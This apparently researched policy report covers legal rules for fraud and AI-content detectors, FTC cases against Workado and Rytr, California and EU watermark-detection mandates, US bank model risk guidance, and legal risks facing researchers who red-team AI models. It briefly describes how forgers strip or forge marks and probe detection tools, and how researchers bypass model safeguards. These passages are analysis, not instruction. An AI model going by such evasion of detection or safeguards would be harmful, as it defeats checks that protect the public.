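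When a fraud detector checks that a caller matches the customer's own voiceprint, it is doing verification, which the draft leaves out of the high-risk category. Comparing the caller with a list of known fraudsters looks more like the database matching in the table. A fraudster who doesn't know about the list is hardly taking part in the comparison, though a bank could argue that speaking counts as active participation. A newspaper could use the same deepfake detector as the police without making it high-risk. This difference makes sense because a newspaper's error wouldn't send anyone to prison.

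### Protecting a voice that can't be changed

Illinois lawmakers stated the main reason for their biometric privacy law in its text. People can change a stolen social security number but not their body, so someone whose biometric data leaks "has no recourse". This argument is strong for fingerprints but somewhat weaker for the voices of people who speak in public, since a criminal can clone those from a short recording without stealing a voiceprint. But a stolen voiceprint can also help identify an anonymous speaker, and most people have not published hours of their own speech.

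Companies can reduce their legal risk by keeping voiceprints under their owners' control. The European Commission treats a check as verification if the stored data is on the person's phone or identity card, or in an encrypted database that only the person can unlock. This approach also helped Apple defeat a lawsuit in Illinois over its fingerprint and face login. A state appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple did not collect or possess the data because it stayed on users' own devices.

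Another method scrambles the voiceprint with a secret key before storing it. If the database leaks, the company can cancel the scrambled version and make a new one with a different key. This addresses much of the lawmakers' concern about leaks, but the company still collects a voiceprint, so it needs consent in Illinois.

Some monitors don't need a voiceprint. Google's scam detection for Pixel phones runs on the phone itself, checks calls for patterns typical of scams and doesn't keep the audio. It also plays a beep to notify the other person that it is on.

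None of these designs can fully replace a shared list of fraudsters' voices. A phone that stores only its owner's voiceprint can't show a bank that the same stranger has called 40 other customers this week, and a detector of synthetic speech will miss a fraudster who uses his own voice.

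## AI-content detectors under advertising and transparency law

Software that checks whether a chatbot wrote a text doesn't need voiceprints, so biometric law poses little risk to its maker. In the US, the company's advertising is a greater legal risk. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, put one such company under a 20-year order for exaggerating its detector's accuracy. Four months later, the agency cancelled an order against a company whose software could write fake reviews. California and the EU now require the makers of generative systems to help people detect those systems' output.

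### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its detector as over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs like ChatGPT and Claude. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim and that the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing. The detector's model had allegedly been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

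Workado settled. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes nine provisions, none of which is a fine. The company can keep selling the detector, but it must

- make no claim about how well any of its AI-content detectors works unless the claim isn't misleading and it already has reliable evidence,
- keep that evidence,
- describe the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making the claim,
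- email eligible customers about the settlement, and
- send the FTC a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three.

The FTC approved the final order by 3 votes to 0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the approval to 28 August 2025. Breaking such an order can cost up to $53,088 per violation.

The evidence must also be recent enough to support the claim. A test on text from GPT-4 is weak evidence that a detector works on text from a model released this year, so Workado would have to keep retesting its detector to keep advertising an accuracy figure. It could avoid the expense by making no accuracy claims, but few people would then buy the detector.

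The rule also protects other detector companies. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, argued that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach customers. A company that has paid for proper tests and can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy will lose sales to one that invents a 98% figure.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Mufarrige also said that Workado's detector "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is fair depends on what the 53% measured. The agency's press release presents it as accuracy on general-purpose content, but its published analysis says the model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic *AI-generated* text. Read literally, that is only the share of AI text the detector caught. It doesn't show whether the detector also wrongly flagged half of all human writing, as a coin toss would.

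Suppose a detector catches 53% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If half the texts in a test are AI-written, the detector is right (53% + 99%) / 2 = 76% of the time. If only 2% are AI-written, it is right 0.02 × 53% + 0.98 × 99% = 98% of the time. A program that labeled every text human-written would also be right 98% of the time on the second test.

A seller can get almost any accuracy figure by choosing what to test on. The order should prevent this, because it forbids misleading claims as well as unsupported ones, but it doesn't prescribe a standard test. Buyers would learn more from two separate figures, the share of AI text caught and the false positive rate, which matters more for a school.

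### The order against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing service that included an option for writing testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this option added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so anyone who posted the result would almost certainly be posting something false. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. That December, the agency voted 3 to 2 to approve a final order barring Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose.

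A year later the agency voted 2 to 0 to cancel the order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the original complaint didn't describe a violation of the law. The complaint had accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. In the agency's new view, a company can be liable for this if it supplies deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that its customers will use the product to deceive. The agency found that the complaint established none of these. Rytr's service could be used honestly to draft reviews for customers to edit, and the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review.

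The complaint had also alleged that the service was unfair. Unfairness requires a substantial injury to consumers that the benefits don't outweigh, and the agency found that the complaint had shown neither the injury nor a lack of benefits.

The FTC's other ground for setting aside the Rytr order was political. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its past orders and change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr decision was the first FTC action under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The legal objections were older than the plan, however. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, dissented in 2024, arguing that the case against Rytr would apply equally to anyone who makes pencils, printers or typewriters.

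Unlike a pencil, the software can invent false details, which weakens the comparison between them. If a customer types "good boots" and gets a paragraph about a wet week in the Alps, the software has made up the trip. But the customer still has to post the paragraph, and the complaint didn't show that any customer had done so.

### Why the two cases are only partly alike

The FTC accused Workado, which detects AI text, of making a false claim itself, but it accused Rytr, which generates AI text, of selling a tool that its customers might misuse. Because the accusations differ, the two cases are not clear evidence of a regulatory asymmetry, even though Workado is under an order until 2045 and Rytr is under none.

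The law would probably treat the two companies the same way if their situations were reversed. If Rytr had advertised that 98% of its reviews were true, it would have needed evidence. If schools used Workado's detector to accuse honest students, the reasoning in the Rytr decision would make it hard for the FTC to ban the detector, because it also has legitimate uses. When the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, it said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do, and cited its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot service as a "robot lawyer".

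A change of government doesn't explain the difference either, because Ferguson was already chairman when the agency brought the Workado case. The agency finalised its order in the case a month after the AI Action Plan came out.

The Rytr decision gives companies one reason to avoid monitoring. A company is liable if it knows or has reason to know that its customers are deceiving people, and the agency decided that records of users generating thousands of reviews were not enough to show such knowledge. If Rytr had searched shopping sites for reviews generated with its tool, it might have found some and gained the knowledge that the case against it lacked.

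### The detector that California requires

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) makes generative AI providers responsible for detection. Since 2 August 2026, it has required them to offer a free public tool that lets people check whether the provider's own system made or altered a picture, video or sound recording. The requirement doesn't cover text, and at first it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users.

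The tool reads a hidden mark that the provider must also put in the pictures, video and audio its system generates. The mark must contain the company's name, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier, which the tool displays. It can be metadata (information attached to the file) or a watermark (a faint pattern in the pixels or sound). The tool must accept both uploaded files and links, and other software must be able to query it automatically.

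The act restricts these tools to protect privacy. Under the 2024 text, a tool couldn't display data that might identify the person who made a picture, which matters to people such as anonymous satirists. The provider couldn't collect personal information from people who used the tool, except the contact details of those who sent feedback and agreed to a reply. It also couldn't keep submitted files for longer than necessary. Someone checking whether an intimate picture of them is a deepfake shouldn't have to leave a copy with an AI company. But the provider must also use feedback to improve the tool, which is harder if it can't keep the pictures the tool got wrong.

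The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider without a detection tool could owe about $1.8 million a year. Only public authorities can sue (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). This makes the act much less risky for companies than the Illinois biometric law, which lets any affected person sue.

California changed these rules on 30 September 2026 with SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The law removes the threshold of a million users, so the act now applies to a small start-up with a public image generator as well as to Google. It also lets a provider direct users to another company's detection tool instead of building its own, as long as that tool can read the provider's marks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes these changes.

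SB 1000 also renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool detects a mark and can't identify AI content that has lost it. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, gave several reasons for the rewrite in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Some marks don't survive file compression or added noise, and people can forge them. Visible labels can also lead people to assume that anything without a label is authentic. The new law therefore drops a requirement to offer users a visible label.

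The privacy rules also changed, and a tool may now display personal information if the person concerned has expressly agreed. Providers may use personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they submit, only as strictly necessary to comply with the law. The text of the law, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), no longer expressly limits how long a provider can keep other content. A provider could therefore probably keep a misclassified picture of a landscape to improve its tool, but not one of an identifiable person unless compliance required it.

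None of this applies to a company that sells only detectors. From January 2027, however, the act will require large social media platforms and search engines to check the content they distribute for standard marks and show users what they find. Another law signed the same day as SB 1000 amends the details of that duty.

### Article 50 and the EU code of practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, video or audio to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

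In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) describe their earlier proposal that nobody should release a generator to the public without demonstrating a reliable detector for its output and making that detector available. They report that the proposal influenced the EU's AI Act, although the Act doesn't make a detector a condition of release.

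Another proposed method does not require marking the content. A provider could keep a private log of everything its system generates and compare suspicious content with the log, as a plagiarism checker does. This could work well for text, which is hard to watermark. But the provider would have to store everything its users had generated, including things they would rather it did not keep.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it must offer a public tool for detecting their content, which Article 50 doesn't specifically require them to do. The tool must usually be free, though smaller companies may charge if it is expensive to run. Signatories don't have to offer forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in content that has lost its mark. According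 to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the code treats forensic methods as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

According to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, about half of the code's 190 signatories are small or recently established companies. Only 82, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the section for providers, which contains the promise to offer detection.

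| | California act, as amended | Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| Public detection tool | Required, and free | Promised by companies that sign the code, and usually free |
| Privacy limits on the tool | In the act itself | General data protection law |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 for systems with over a million monthly users; 30 September 2026 for others | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
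| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per violation per day, or $50,000 for falsely claiming the temporary exemption for technology that assists disabled people | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The high-risk rules could also apply to an EU provider that offered its tool to the police for checking evidence. They would probably not apply to a tool that only reads metadata, since such simple software is unlikely to count as AI.

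### How well the required tools work

In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video, checked 13 companies that appeared to have enough users to fall under the California act. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok, as well as makers of AI voices, music and avatars. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool, which seems to breach the law. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests. Only one company's tool identified all the images made by its own generator.

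This is a poor result, because a company's own output should be the easiest for it to detect, since it controls both the generator that adds the mark and the tool that reads it. A miss could mean that the generator never added a mark, that the mark was lost before the image reached the tool, or that the tool failed to read it, and each fault needs a different repair. Identifying every image is also a strict standard, and a tool that misses one image in 50 would fail it but still be useful.

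The census took place within weeks of the California deadline, and existing systems had until December to comply with the EU's rule, so some of the missing tools may have been late. A company with no tool from 2 August through 30 September could owe California $300,000 (60 days at $5,000 a day), which is unlikely to worry the largest companies on the list. California sets no minimum detection rate, so a company with a bad tool may be in a much safer legal position than one with no tool.

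### Do these tools help or displace independent detectors?

If a company's tool finds the company's mark in a picture, that is strong evidence that the company's AI made or altered the picture, unless somebody forged the mark. If the tool finds nothing, the picture could be real, come from another company's generator, or have lost its mark, which happens especially easily when the mark is in metadata. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes the tool the Act requires as "narrower than a general detector".

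Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures a newspaper receives are fakes. Seventy come from companies that mark their output, and 30 come from freely available models that add no marks. If half the marks disappear when people take screenshots or edit the files, the companies' tools will identify 35 fakes and miss 65. To have any chance of finding the rest, the newspaper would need an independent detector, which looks for statistical traces of AI.

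The two kinds of tool therefore complement each other, but the required tools may make independent detectors look worse. Suppose an independent detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the 900 real pictures. Used on all 1,000 pictures, it would flag 80 fakes and 18 real pictures, so 18% of its flags would be wrong. Used only on the pictures the companies' tools had left, it would flag 52 fakes and the same 18 real pictures, so 26% of its flags would be wrong, even though the detector was as good as before.

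The free tools could displace independent detectors if people take "no mark found" to mean that a picture is real and don't check further. They could also compete more directly as companies begin to share marks. Google has worked with OpenAI, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and others on its SynthID watermark, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). A tool that recognised the output of all these companies would be much more useful to a newspaper than one that recognised only Google's.

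Independent companies could benefit from the same rules. SB 1000 lets small providers rely on another company's verification tool, which creates customers for companies that build good ones. The European Commission also let companies that make only marking or detection technology sign the EU code. Because California requires tools that other software can query, an independent company could check a picture against every provider's tool at once, then run its own detector if none of them identified it.

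A forger can use a public detection tool to test altered copies of a picture until the tool no longer recognises one. California therefore lets providers restrict access to protect their systems and, since September, to prevent malicious use. An independent detection company that sends thousands of queries a day could look much like a forger, and the provider that decides whether to block it may also be its competitor.

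The required tools so far offer little competition to commercial detectors for text. California's act does not cover text, and the EU code, according to the law firm PLMJ, has separate access rules for less reliable methods such as watermark detection in free-form text. People who want to know whether a chatbot wrote something still mostly depend on companies like Workado, and on whether those companies can support their advertised accuracy.

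## Bank fraud and money-laundering monitors under model risk guidance

Since 2011, US regulators have advised banks to test their monitors themselves, including the ones they buy, whereas a school that buys an AI-text detector often has to trust the seller's accuracy figure. Banks complained that the testing delayed better monitors by months. In April 2026 the regulators replaced the advice with a weaker version, which still covers fraud classifiers but excludes generative AI.

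### From an alert to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A large bank handles too many payments for its staff to review, so software picks out the ones worth checking.

The simplest software follows rules. One rule might raise an alert when a customer deposits more than $8,000 in cash in a week. Banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, so criminals often try to stay under that amount. A classifier instead learns from past cases, scores each payment or customer, and raises an alert when the score is high enough.

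An investigator then reviews the alert and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. Most alerts don't lead to one. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, published a survey in 2018 in which 19 banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The share of alerts that led to a report was probably a little higher, since one report can cover several alerts.

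Fraud monitors work in much the same way, but they may have only seconds to block a payment. Banks also get better feedback on them, because customers usually complain when somebody steals their money. By contrast, a bank seldom learns whether a suspicious activity report helped the police. It also can't identify every report it should have filed but didn't, as the Bank Policy Institute (2021) told regulators.

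### What the 2011 guidance recommended

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, covers quantitative methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It applies to models that price loans or calculate capital as well as to monitors. For each model, a bank should

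- write documentation that lets somebody unfamiliar with the model understand how it works and where its limits are,
- have people with no stake in the result validate it,
- keep checking that it works as intended, with a review at least once a year, and
- compare its output with what actually happened.

The last step is hard for a money-laundering monitor because the bank rarely finds out whether a customer was laundering money. Banks can instead investigate a sample of customers just below the alert threshold. Suppose the threshold is $8,000 in cash deposits a week, and 20,000 customers deposit between $6,000 and $8,000. Staff investigate 500 of them and find five who look suspicious, which suggests that the rule misses about 200 in that group. Lowering the threshold to $6,000 would catch those 200, but it would also flag about 19,800 customers who had done nothing suspicious.

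### The regulators' assurances

SR 11-7 is guidance and doesn't have the force of law, but the Bank Policy Institute reported that bank examiners frequently treated it as binding. Ignoring it was risky in any case. Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* points out that the law does require a reasonably designed system for catching money laundering, and a regulator could easily decide that an unvalidated monitor falls short.

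In December 2018, regulators tried to reassure banks with a joint statement encouraging them to experiment with new methods, including AI. They said a failed pilot project would not by itself lead to criticism. Testing a better monitor could also have produced evidence against a bank, but the regulators promised that if a new AI monitor found suspicious activity that the bank's existing process had missed, they would not automatically assume the existing process was deficient.

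The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) told banks that a simple tool that flags transactions above a set value probably isn't a model. Under the statement, banks could make smaller changes to a model without validating it again, didn't need to run duplicate tests, and could choose to accept more alerts in order to catch more crime. The statement still described independent validation of automated monitoring systems as part of prudent risk management.

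### What banks said about delays

The regulators published the statement together with a request for information, which asked banks whether the guidance was delaying improvements to their monitors.

Rowe and Strand (2021), writing for the American Bankers Association, gave the most detailed answer. They reported that examiners often required a bank to run a new system alongside the old one for six to twelve months or longer to investigate any differences between the two. Examiners expected one bank to validate each of the roughly 60 rules in its monitor. Several bankers said they delayed or dropped changes when they weren't sure whether the changes were big enough to need validation.

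Rowe and Strand suggested testing new monitors on past data instead of running two systems side by side. This would be faster, but a bank's records contain investigators' findings mainly for payments that the old monitor flagged. Staff would still have to investigate payments that only the new monitor flagged.

The Bank Policy Institute also reported "substantial delays". Some of its members had spent significant resources documenting whether their software would recognise absurd spellings of names on sanctions lists, such as "N0Rth K0Re@". Others found it hard to switch off rules that led to very few reports, because examiners might object to any loss of coverage. The Consumer Bankers Association (2021) warned that months of extra review could prevent banks from reporting useful information, and complained that non-bank money-transfer companies face much less scrutiny of similar software.

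Small banks were less affected. The Independent Community Bankers of America (2021) said that many of its members look for suspicious activity in regular reports and don't use advanced models. When they do change a system, extra testing and close monitoring often last days or weeks.

None of the four letters gives a dollar figure for validation, although Rowe and Strand called it expensive, partly because few outside firms do the work. All four letters came from lobby groups with an interest in lighter supervision, and most of their examples are anonymous. One regional bank told the American Bankers Association that validation had caused it no delay. Some Bank Policy Institute members treated nearly all their money-laundering tools as models under the guidance, while others treated far fewer that way, so banks' own choices caused part of the delay.

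The American Bankers Association also did not want the guidance changed. It said SR 11-7 had worked well for ten years and asked for clearer examples of what counts as a model. But it reported that none of the bankers it consulted could cite a case where the additional layers of review had found a problem with an anti-money-laundering system. If that is typical, those layers added little to the compliance tests and audits that banks already had to run.

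### Why validation matters

A bad monitor can miss a lot of crime. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Department of Justice, the bank's software left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, and three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

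The Bank Policy Institute's list of validation steps includes checking that a monitor covers all the transactions it should. That check would have exposed TD Bank's gap, but the main difficulty was getting the bank to act on such findings. Prosecutors said that managers knew about weaknesses in the system and held back spending on it.

TD Bank's penalty included a cap on the growth of its US business. This also weakens the case for the more permissive standard that the Consumer Bankers Association wanted for money-laundering monitors, which it based partly on the argument that they don't directly affect a bank's financial health.

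False positives hurt customers. If a monitor keeps raising alerts about a restaurant that deposits a lot of cash, the bank may decide that the account isn't worth the trouble and close it. The law forbids the bank to tell the owner about a suspicious activity report, so the owner may never learn why or get a chance to explain. The New York Times reported in 2023 on hundreds of people whose banks had closed their accounts, often without giving a reason. Nobody outside the banks can tell how many of those closures began with a monitor's mistake.

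Validation can reveal that nearly all of a rule's alerts are false alarms. But regulators have pressed banks harder to avoid missing crime than to avoid bothering innocent customers. The 2021 statement let banks accept more alerts in return for better coverage. Banks also risk a penalty if they fail to report a criminal, but usually lose only the customer if they close an honest customer's account.

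### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The only stated reason is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, the guidance still covers other AI models and traditional statistical models.

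The new text gives banks much of what they asked for in 2021. It drops the yearly review and lets a bank use a model before validating it if the need is urgent and the bank adds suitable controls. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under it, a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply, although regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

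The revision was less helpful for money-laundering monitors in two ways. The guidance treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than other models and recommends overseeing them more rigorously. The Bank Policy Institute had argued that money-laundering monitors typically matter less to a bank's finances than its other models. The regulators also withdrew the 2021 statement (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026), so banks lost its specific assurances about minor changes and duplicate tests.

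The table shows how the old and new guidance would probably treat some common tools.

| Tool | SR 11-7, as explained in 2021 | Guidance of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single rule that flags large cash deposits | Probably not a model | Outside |
| Monitor made up of many rules | Depends on the bank and the examiner | Outside, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the rules |
| Classifier that scores payments for fraud | Model | Inside |
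| Statistical model that scores loan applicants | Model | Inside |
| Generative chatbot for customers | Unclear, because its output is text | Outside |
| Generative AI agent that investigates alerts | Unclear | Outside |

The guidance therefore covers a bank's fraud classifier but not its customer chatbot. The regulators drew this line by type of technology, not by whether a system is a monitor, so the guidance also covers credit-scoring models and excludes AI agents that investigate alerts. The EU's AI Act instead goes by intended purpose, and it exempts fraud detection from one of its high-risk categories.

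A bank that replaces its old rules with a classifier comes under the guidance, including its recommendations on validation and documentation. If it instead buys a generative AI agent to do the same job, it remains outside the guidance, even though the agent's mistakes may be harder to predict and test for. This difference probably won't decide many purchases, because the guidance isn't enforceable.

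### What still applies to generative AI in banks

Generative AI is changing so quickly that detailed guidance on it could soon be out of date. Regulators can reasonably hold off on writing it, but the speed of change is a poor reason to test such systems less. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still address the risks, and the April guidance tells them to work out appropriate controls for any tool it doesn't cover.

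Banks must also follow laws that apply regardless of the type of software they use. If a bank lets a generative AI agent dismiss alerts, the bank remains responsible under the Bank Secrecy Act for the reports it should have filed. If it uses one to reject loan applicants, it must still give them specific reasons and must not discriminate. Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine inspections by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

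In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use "super intelligence", its new name for AI (OCC 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest. Its 16 components include testing, documentation, human oversight, cybersecurity and the risks of relying on vendors, and it mentions both fraud detection and customer service. It advises examiners to focus on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the software is. A simple agent that can send money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

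The framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). At a large national bank, the fraud classifier and the chatbot now each have a set of non-binding recommendations, so little of the asymmetry from April remains. The chatbot's recommendations may even be harder to follow, because banks have validated conventional models for years and have much less experience testing generative ones.

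The OCC's framework covers only the banks it supervises. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own questions and risk tiers for AI in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to go further and reverse the federal regulators' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance.

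## Outside researchers who test AI models and software

Researchers who test somebody else's chatbot often lack the support a bank has when it tests a monitor it has bought. The bank can ask the vendor for help, and its regulator wants it to run the test. In the US, the researchers may risk a lawsuit or criminal charges under computer-misuse or copyright law, and the chatbot's maker can ban them for breaking its rules. In 2024 the US government refused to give AI researchers a copyright exemption, mainly because it thought copyright law wasn't what was stopping them.

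### Three legal risks in the US

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. Companies can also sue under it, usually if the misuse cost them at least $5,000.

Courts have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2016, researchers who wanted to create fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to protect them from prosecution. The judge dismissed the case in 2020 because he concluded that breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database.

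Somebody who logs in to a chatbot with their own account and types unwelcome questions is probably not committing a computer crime. The risk rises once the company tells them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. A tester who comes back after a ban could face the same argument.

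Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) bars people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is often copyrighted, so the ban can cover a researcher who bypasses these measures to look for security flaws. A copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each violation without proving any loss, and a wilful violation for profit is a crime.

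Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 on the Copyright Office's advice. One exemption has covered good-faith security research since 2016, but the researcher must have lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the system's operator. A chatbot normally runs on its maker's servers, so this exemption is little use to testers without the maker's permission.

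The last risk comes from the terms of service that users must accept. Park and Albert (2024) treat contract law separately from the two statutes in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*. A researcher can comply with both statutes and still break the terms. The company could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show what the breach cost it. It could more easily close the researcher's account, which can do more harm if the researcher's other work depends on the same model.

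### What security researchers reported

Software researchers complained about legal threats long before chatbots, but for years the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In the best-known case, Princeton researchers withdrew an accepted paper after a threat under section 1201.

In 2015, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on telecoms policy, brought together companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to discuss how people should report software flaws. One of their working groups surveyed 414 security researchers, about half of them in the US. According to NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw.

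Fear of a lawsuit didn't stop most of the researchers surveyed from disclosing flaws, since 92% generally coordinated their disclosures in some way and only 4% typically kept flaws to themselves. But the working group expected its sample to favour people who had already dealt with disclosure, because it promoted the survey through the press, social media and personal contacts. Anyone who had left the field for fear of a lawsuit would have been unlikely to answer.

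In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017), two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking each for permission to test the security of one product. Thirty companies responded. Some welcomed the research, but most either would not discuss permission or attached significant restrictions. In a separate survey of more than 100 researchers, almost a quarter reported legal threats or action over their work.

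A company that doesn't reply isn't making a threat, and its lawyers have little to gain from giving a stranger written permission. The study also covered only consumer products, and the survey relied on researchers' self-reports. But recruitment for the study also provided some evidence, as three other researchers agreed to send the requests and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from the companies.

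In *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, 69% said someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action or arrest. This figure can't be compared with the earlier one of almost a quarter, because it includes threats against employers and many respondents were journalists who report on criminals and leaked data.

A legal threat can work even if the law doesn't support it. Researchers interviewed for a Lawfare article said such threats were disruptive and expensive even when the sender had a doubtful case and never went to court.

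### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also try to avoid harming anyone and must use what they learn primarily to improve security or safety.

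The policy greatly reduced the risk of federal charges, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors or later administrations, and companies can still sue under the same Act.

The policy may not cover much AI testing. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives worse career advice to women has found a fault, but not an obvious security flaw. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026) that the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

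### Export controls on intrusion software

Researchers also worried about sharing what they found. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2017) listed export controls, computer-misuse law and circumvention law among their legal problems.

The dispute began with export controls on spyware. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export controls for weapons and sensitive technology. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, its members added controls on systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", and on the know-how for developing it.

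Defenders need much of the same technology as attackers. A company that hires people to attack its own network has to give them attack tools, and a researcher who reports a flaw often includes code to prove it is real. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, critics pointed out that a researcher might need a licence to send that code to a software maker abroad, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. The department received more than 250 comments, nearly all critical, and dropped the proposal. The US then asked the other countries to renegotiate.

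Because the American proposal never took effect, most of the evidence against it consisted of predictions by its opponents. One event that supported them came in September 2015, when HP stopped sponsoring a contest in Tokyo that paid researchers for finding new flaws, citing the difficulty of complying with the export rules. The dispute may also have affected NTIA's survey, which ran soon afterwards. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* links the survey's findings on legal fears to the "debacle" of the year before.

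In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted from their export controls technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. The US controls took effect in March 2022, with an exception that lets companies export most of the controlled tools to most countries without a licence. Some sales still need one, including many to foreign governments. The original controls depended on what a tool could do, which is often the same for attackers and defenders. The revised ones also depend on why somebody is sharing it and with whom.

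### A proposed safe harbour for AI research

Researchers can test most software on their own computers, but they can reach the most widely used AI models only as customers of the companies that make them. Those companies can therefore see the tests and stop them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, compared the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Several companies prohibited users from trying to bypass a model's safeguards, even to test them. Some had a safe harbour, but it usually covered only traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

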